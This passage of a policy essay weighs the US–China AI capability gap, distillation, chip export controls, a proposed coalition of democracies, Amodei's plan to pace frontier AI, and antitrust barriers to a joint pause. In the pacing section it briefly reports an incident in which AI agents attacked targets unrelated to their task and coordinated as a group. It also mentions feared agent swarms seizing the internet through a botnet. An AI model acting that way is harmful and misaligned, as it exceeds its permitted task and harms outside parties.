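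Later Chinese models came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model from June with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the previous December. Other organisations publish the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports the figure from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's.

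| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks, June 2026 | About 4 months |
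| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | Top US and Chinese models, 2026 report | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and US models, June 2026 | 6 percent |

Estimates of the gap in percentages and in months can both be right. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100, because the test had become too easy to separate them. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average that includes many easy tests will make the two countries' models look nearly equal even when one country's are much better at hard tasks.

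The gap also widens when a task has many steps. *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis' big policy plan* (Clark, 2026), by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute. On 70 narrow cyber tests, GLM-5.2 was closest to an American model released 4.3 months before it, but in a simulated attack on a whole network it only matched one released nearly seven months before it.

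The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the strongest American models were able to run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 of 41 tests, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

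The figures show no steady trend. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may drop up to nine months behind. A lag of the same number of months also represents more progress when the leader is moving faster. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR judged Anthropic's probably has, a seven-month lag now represents as much progress as a 14-month lag did before.

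### How copying shrinks a lead

Distillation is cheap because the developer doesn't have to discover how to solve a hard problem. Instead, the developer collects thousands of answers from a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the good ones and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to improve an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

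Reuters found many such projects in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and concluded that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which draws on more than 80 papers and patents, reports that Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

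On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to TNW. Anthropic had complained in May that Chinese developers were using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

US Commerce Department officials had already raised the accusation privately at talks in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Their defence is partly right, since distillation is legal and common in other countries too. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, and using fake accounts is harder to defend than distillation itself.

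Nobody has established how much of China's progress comes from copying. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation also has limits, because a student model doesn't acquire all of its teacher's abilities and still needs compute for training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, so a copier would have few good answers to learn from.

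Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also shrink a lead. Their users don't need an account with the developer and can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. So even if American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones, a capability only they have today may be available to criminals and small states within months. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would slow this spread.

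### Can a lead compound and leak at the same time?

Anthropic's case for urgency combines two claims that are in tension. The first is that a compute advantage compounds, because a company with more chips can run more of the experiments that lead to better models. If this effect is strong, the American lead should grow without new policies, and waiting a year to tighten export controls should do little damage. The second is that smuggling and copying have kept Chinese developers close behind. If copying works that well, export controls may never secure a long lead.

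If Chinese models are seven months behind and American progress continues at a steady pace, the American lead would reach 12 months after two years only if Chinese developers advanced at about 79 percent of the American pace. For the lead to reach 24 months, they would have to slow to about 29 percent. But if copying let them match any American model within eight months of its release, the lead would never exceed eight months, however few chips they had.

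Acceleration could widen the gap even without US government action. If American developers doubled their pace and Chinese developers did not change theirs, the seven-month lag would grow to more than 15 months in two years. This is the best case for compounding, and it probably overstates the effect. METR estimated a speed-up factor of only 1.4 when it included other companies' models, and Chinese developers also use AI, including American AI, in their research.

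There is little evidence since 2023 that the lead compounds strongly. The United States has restricted chip sales throughout and has several times China's compute, yet Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind on Epoch AI's index and were about six months behind in June. However, the controls may take years to have their full effect. China could draw on its stockpile of foreign memory chips until this year, and the compute needed to train a leading model keeps growing, which makes a shortage harder to work around. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese rivals combined.

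Both claims could be true if compounding increases what American companies discover while copying passes part of it on after a delay. The lead would then depend mostly on who can query the best models. A company can fully protect a model from distillation by never letting outsiders use it, but then it can't sell access to the model. Anthropic wants democracies to lead in the export and everyday use of AI as well as in capability. These goals conflict because each new customer for American AI is also a possible route for copying it.

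The chip lead is unlikely to end in the next few years either. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China increases its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei plans to compensate for its limits in lithography by stacking processors on top of each other, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

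Washington could still lose the advantage much sooner by exporting chips to China. McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own annual production could provide until 2028 or 2029. Washington has just said it will tighten its rules again, but it can't take back chips that have already been delivered. The lead version of the argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against exporting advanced chips than as a claim that democracies have only until 2028 to secure their lead.

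### A lead in what?

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. He warned that if China pulled ahead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines a "lead" and asserts its military value without demonstrating it.

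He writes that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a difference in capability matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. A country whose model scores higher on benchmarks still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to make and use drones. He also finds Amodei's essay contradictory, because Amodei fears that AI could escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the state that owns it.

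Anthropic's May paper describes four kinds of competition: over the capability of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It says that China could win with weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely, and that the competition has no finish line. It still ranks model capability as most important, because a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

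This reply is strongest on cyberattacks. Bauschard asks for a concrete gap in what each side can do, and the tests of Kimi K3 found one. Anthropic also reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, so having such a model first can help a defender. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for drones or for military power in general, and armies usually take much longer to adopt equipment than the predicted "weeks, not years". CSIS finds a similar problem with the export controls themselves, which lack well-defined measures of success.

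### Do export controls make China self-sufficient?

Critics often object that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) puts the company's AI chip sales at $7.5 billion in 2025 and reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. According to Forkast, the research firm Bernstein expects Chinese-made chips to supply 55 percent of the country's market by 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023. Bernstein also expects domestic production capacity to exceed demand in 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* argues that China is only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory and could catch up when the industry moves to a new generation in 2028.

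Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers have still made little progress on the hardest steps. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to American chips would have a "really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own efforts. A related worry is that scarcity will force Chinese developers to invent better algorithms, but Anthropic answers that finding them also takes a lot of compute. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests some gain in efficiency, but not enough of one to close the gap.

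Market share is a poor guide to self-sufficiency. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei's share rises even if it makes no more chips, and a country can supply most of its own market while having far less compute than its rival. But Anthropic's reply doesn't fully answer the objection either. Beijing wanted independence before the controls, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia, and many still do when they can get it. According to Epoch AI, the controls could change this, because developers with no alternative to Huawei's chips would find the faults in its software and Huawei would fix them, making the chips more attractive. This process is at an early stage. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

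AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China limited numbers of chips, with their quality tied to what Chinese companies can already make. The United States would aim for a fixed advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one. This would shrink Huawei's captive market but give up some of the advantage that Anthropic wants to extend.

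Export controls probably speed up the growth of China's chip industry, but from a low base and with most of the effect after 2030. Whether they are worthwhile depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, democracies will have benefited from the controls before most of that speed-up happens. By 2040, China may have its own supply of advanced chips, which would leave democracies with little to withhold.

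## Why would democracies need to act together?

Democracies need each other most to control the supply of advanced chips, because no country can make them alone. Stopping a race between AI companies requires less cooperation, since the leading companies are all American and Congress could slow them with one law. In 2026 Amodei proposed both a coalition of democracies and a plan for pacing AI development. The coalition depends on other countries much more than the first steps of the pacing plan do.

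### What one country cannot do alone

An export ban works only if every country that can supply the product joins in. American, Japanese and South Korean controls would achieve much less if the Netherlands let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. This is the strongest reason to coordinate, but about five governments would need to agree, rather than democracies in general.

Strict rules in one country can also push AI development elsewhere. A company can avoid a rule on training models by training them abroad, though a rule on sales is harder to avoid because the company must obey it to reach the country's customers. But the dangers of recursive self-improvement arise inside a company before it sells anything, so a rule on sales comes too late. How many companies would move is uncertain, since data centres take years to build and researchers may not want to leave.

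Compatible testing would save companies from proving the same thing to every government. Amodei adds that regulators could learn from each other how best to measure risks. The savings are probably small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They matter more to small countries that cannot hire enough specialists to run their own tests. Relying on one shared test is also risky, because a dangerous ability that it misses would go unnoticed in every country that uses it.

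Finally, attacks and accidents cross borders, as the WannaCry program did when it spread to British hospitals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No country could protect itself from that by regulating only its own companies. But this is a reason to cooperate with every country, including China, so it does little to support a coalition of democracies in particular.

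### Why companies race when they would prefer not to

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back for safety or speed up. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by speeding up. Speeding up is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both speed up and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

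A regulator can change the result by fining companies that speed up. Holding back becomes the better choice once the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is greater than 1. A fine of 2 would be enough if the regulator caught more than half of violations, and a smaller fine would be enough with better inspection.

The companies may be in a different game, though. If a disaster would hurt the winner too, speeding up while the rival holds back might be worth only 2 instead of 4. Each company would then hold back if it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to do so. In this version, good evidence about what the other is doing would be enough, without a fine.

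Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites support for both versions. He quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in the second game would say this, but a company in the first could also say it without giving anything up. He also quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes the race as a problem where each company believes it gains by defecting. Felstead adds that each company might think itself more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going.

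That belief can undermine even a sincere promise. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that a company could set its own speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". If every company considers its rivals less cautious, each will be tempted to use the exception.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Another reason, according to Amodei, is that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The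 letter's failure is therefore only weak evidence that competition stopped companies from pausing.

Governments can face the same game, but no authority above them can impose a fine. So a coalition would have to rely on benefits it could withhold from a member that broke the rules.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei set out his design for a coalition of democracies in June 2026. He thinks AI may become the main source of military and economic power, and that a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A single country could do a good part of several of the coalition's six areas of work alone.

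| Area | What members would do | What one country could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries | Little, unless it controls a step that nobody else can replace |
| Risk rules | Adopt compatible standards for cyber, biological and autonomy risks, and track misuse together | Test the models sold at home |
| Shared benefits | Spread AI's economic gains faster, for example by aligning how they approve drugs | Reform its own approval system |
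| Mutual defence | Make enough AI cyberdefences, drones and classified compute, and share intelligence | A lot if it is large, little if it is small |
| No AI-powered repression | Reject it and adopt legal safeguards against it | Almost all of it |
| Economic cooperation | Coordinate support for workers if AI destroys jobs | Most of it, though a crisis could spread from abroad |

Each coalition member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies that already agree with each other and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so. He writes that, ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

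The benefits could well attract members. A country without its own chip industry would gain a great deal from secure access to chips, and each new member would enlarge the market for the others. The coalition could also threaten to withhold chips from a member that used AI to repress its citizens. But the threat would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

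Adding members also makes the supply chain harder to protect. Suppose each member has an independent 2 percent chance every year of letting restricted technology leak to a rival. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10 percent with five members and about 45 percent with 30. These numbers are invented, but they suggest a reason to share risk rules widely and the most sensitive technology with only a few members. Amodei's design includes both the rules and the technology in the same package.

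The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the plan because it would wall democracies off from autocracies. The Cold War comparison best fits the proposals on the supply chain and mutual defence. Compatible safety tests and aligned drug approvals don't depend on having an adversary, and governments could pursue them even if they rejected the rest of the plan.

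### The plan to pace the frontier

In January 2026 Amodei still considered it untenable to slow AI substantially, because authoritarian countries would simply keep going. By September he had changed his mind for two reasons. One was the acceleration of AI research since about the summer. The other was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

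1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside experts the kind of access its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
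3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In the race game, these evaluators raise the chance of catching a company that speeds up, so the other two steps depend on them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. A company can take this step alone because letting inspectors in barely slows its research.

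The second step is "democratic" mainly because of where the companies are based. In September Amodei described an arrangement between companies, nearly all of them American. It would need no foreign government and no vote by citizens. However, he also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate.

Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the heads of rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Elon Musk, agreed with the plan within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. Their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do, since the race game predicts that companies will welcome a limit on everyone but still speed up until one exists.

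### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a US law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
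2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine every frontier model. The government can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan becomes compulsory.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
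5. **Pacing the frontier.** A model that reaches a set level of capability cannot go further unless safety and security have improved to match.

His June proposal focused on testing models and blocking their release. The November version also covers what companies do with models they have not released.

The speed limit would start when a company finished training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. For the next 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable, though its researchers could keep using older models. This would give evaluators time to look for problems in the new model before the company used it to develop a successor. A qualified government agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

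In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. The delay is longer than 60 days because the company has to wait again after each major model. It is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

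Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar results for the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If the rule covered only "significantly" better models, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

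Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, though it may extend this. The wait it proposes for everyone is four to six times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The race game also predicts that a company will accept a stricter limit if its rivals must accept it too. The 14-day wait is better evidence than a promise to pause, because Anthropic has actually accepted a delay, but the shortness of the delay also shows how little the company was willing to do alone.

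Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland's modelling suggests the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The postponement may still be worthwhile, because Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Lifland's figure does not measure those benefits.

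### How much time could companies buy together?

A leading company can slow down only until another overtakes it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leader is in the coalition, 2 months ahead of another member company and 12 months ahead of a rival outside the coalition.

| Who slows down | Time available | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 2 months | The second company catches up |
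| Both companies | Up to 12 months | The rival catches up with the leader |
| Both companies, if copying saves the rival 4 months | Up to 8 months | The rival catches up sooner |

By coordinating, the two companies gain 6 to 10 months that neither could use alone. But the second company started only 10 months ahead of the rival, so a 12-month slowdown would leave it 2 months behind. If it refused to fall behind, the slowdown could last at most 10 months, or 6 with copying. The weaker partner can therefore decide how long a joint slowdown lasts.

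The real lead is probably shorter. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, while recent measurements mostly put the gap at about four to eight months. These measurements already include the effects of past copying. A four-month delay from the 60-day speed limit would use up half of an eight-month lead and all of a four-month one. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei hopes for, would exceed the lead.

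Copying can also mean that the leaders lose less of their lead by slowing down. If a rival relied completely on copying, it would slow down whenever the leaders did and never overtake them. Chinese companies also do their own research, so the actual situation is somewhere between this extreme and the illustration. How much they depend on American models therefore matters as much for pacing as for the lead.

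Amodei wants tighter export controls partly to increase the time available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Export controls are where pacing does need other democracies, because the United States cannot maintain the chip lead without the countries that make chipmaking machines and memory. Lifland doubts that any realistic lead would be enough. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, which would probably require a deal with China.

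### Why competition law stands in the way

Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

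Safety might not be a valid defence even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any deal. But companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could pay three times the damages if they lost. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

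The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but companies have little reason to trust each other. Separate contracts with the same auditor carry more risk but are still easier to defend than a formal pact. A pause needs commitments, inspections and penalties to work, but a court would use them as evidence against it.

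A change in American law would not solve the problem everywhere. The EU's treaties prohibit agreements between companies that limit technical development, although some can qualify for an exception if consumers benefit. Companies that sell AI in Europe would also have to satisfy European competition law. This gives democracies a practical reason to coordinate, though Amodei's coalition design leaves it out.

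### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

Some U.S. senators have tried to remove the antitrust obstacle by adding an exemption for AI to a defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed this request as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

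Other critics have made the same accusation. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption a ruse, propose a way to organise safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

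The accusation is strongest against a broad exemption. Companies could use it to delay expensive research, keep prices high and hold their positions, and outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from caution. It is weaker against the speed limit, which mostly restrains whoever has the best model, so a company further behind could keep using its own models to catch up. The fifth principle could favour incumbents more, because they have the largest safety teams and would find it easiest to prove that safety had kept pace.

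Anthropic has also faced the opposite complaint, that a federal bill it drafted was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that AI safety advocates objected to the leaked draft in October because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. A company can benefit from a weak law as well as from one that burdens its competitors.

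Felstead would rather have a narrow solution than a general antitrust exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on which safety agreements they would accept. Better still, Congress could require developers to stop when their models reached specified levels of capability. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the legal problem disappears. The government, rather than the companies, would also set the pace. In June Felstead considered legislation the least likely solution in the near term. Amodei's November principles take the same approach, which makes the case for a broad exemption much weaker than in September.

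### Could democracies start at home?

If a national law can stop the race between American companies, the United States could build its own system first and form a coalition later. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace development, with almost no further preparation. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal rules also starts with domestic governance.

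An April 2025 paper by the policy analyst Dean Ball, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a lighter domestic system. The government would license private bodies to certify AI developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could, and a developer could join without waiting for its competitors.

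Amodei would also allow private organisations to test models, but would make the tests compulsory. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability, which rules out the central bargain in Ball's proposal. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. In the race game, a voluntary system works only if protection from lawsuits is worth more to a company than speeding up. The least cautious developer, which regulators most need to reach, might decide that it isn't.

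Starting with domestic rules has advantages. Congress can change an American law without renegotiating a treaty, and other countries can see which tests work before they adopt them. The United States would also struggle to persuade allies to accept common rules it had not yet imposed on its own companies.

Chip controls can't wait in the same way, because a machine that one ally sells this year will keep making chips for many years. Few other democracies could copy the American approach to pacing, since most have no frontier company to slow down. They would share the risks of whatever pace Washington chose, and they could influence it mainly through access to their markets and, in a few cases, control over parts of the chip supply chain.

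## What have democracies done together so far?

Since 2023, democracies have issued many joint statements on frontier AI and run some useful joint tests, but they have made few rules that bind companies. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which applies in 27 democracies. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, has no federal law on frontier AI safety. Its newest national measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary.

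### Joint agreements since 2023

| Joint measure | Started | Who takes part | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking machines | 2022–23 | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Yes, through separate national laws |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | Seven large democracies and companies that volunteer | No |
| AI summits | 2023 | Changes each time; China has attended | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | No |
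| EU AI Act | In force 2024 | 27 EU members | Yes, with fines |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature 2024 | European and other states, including the United States | Only on states that ratify it |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | United States and chip-supply partners | No |

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and by October had agreed on an 11-point code of conduct that covers testing models, reporting their limits and protecting them from theft. The code is voluntary. About 20 organisations answered the OECD's first questionnaire, published in 2025, on how they apply it, but companies reporting on themselves are unlikely to reveal much that they would rather hide.

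The AI summits began with safety and moved away from it. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI's risks. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or release a model that exceeded them. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The name also changed, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The broader agenda gave poorer countries more reason to attend, but it left less time for frontier models.

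The network of AI safety institutes has done the most practical work. Its founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. According to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, members have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 they published their points of agreement on automated testing. They have also renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The British and American institutes' joint tests of Kimi K3 found a gap in hacking ability that ordinary benchmarks would have missed. But the network can't stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

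The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and by September 2025 too few had done so. Even in force, it would do little about frontier AI, because it mainly protects human rights when governments use AI, lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, and exempts national security.

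Pax Silica comes closest to the supply-chain part of Amodei's coalition. The United States launched this declaration on chips, minerals and AI infrastructure in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking machines, attended the launch but did not sign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined in January 2026. Washington evidently chose partners for what they could contribute to the supply chain. That makes sense for securing chips, but it means that membership doesn't indicate how a state will use AI on its citizens.

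### The EU as a coalition of democracies

The EU already has much of what a wider coalition would need, including shared law, a regulator and a court that can overrule member states. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The law applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so the EU can regulate frontier AI even though it has few frontier companies of its own.

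A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing the code doesn't exempt a company from the law, so Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies. By contrast, a company can ignore the Hiroshima code.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as in hiring or lending. These rules were due in August 2026, and the proposal would postpone them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The duties on frontier developers, which matter most for the critical window, were already in force, though critics of European regulation often treat the proposed delay as evidence that the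 whole Act is failing.

The Act shares a weakness with other rules on sales. Its duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### National and state laws

Other democracies have acted separately. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, and Japan passed a law that mainly promotes AI. The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

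In the United States, the first frontier AI laws came from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who warn of serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports.

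These laws mostly make companies keep promises they wrote themselves. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a developer that spends billions on chips, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more. But the laws also have effects outside the places that passed them, because a developer cannot easily write one safety framework for California and another for Texas.

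### What followed the calls to slow down

Rival company heads backed Amodei's pacing plan in September 2026 but did not persuade the White House. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

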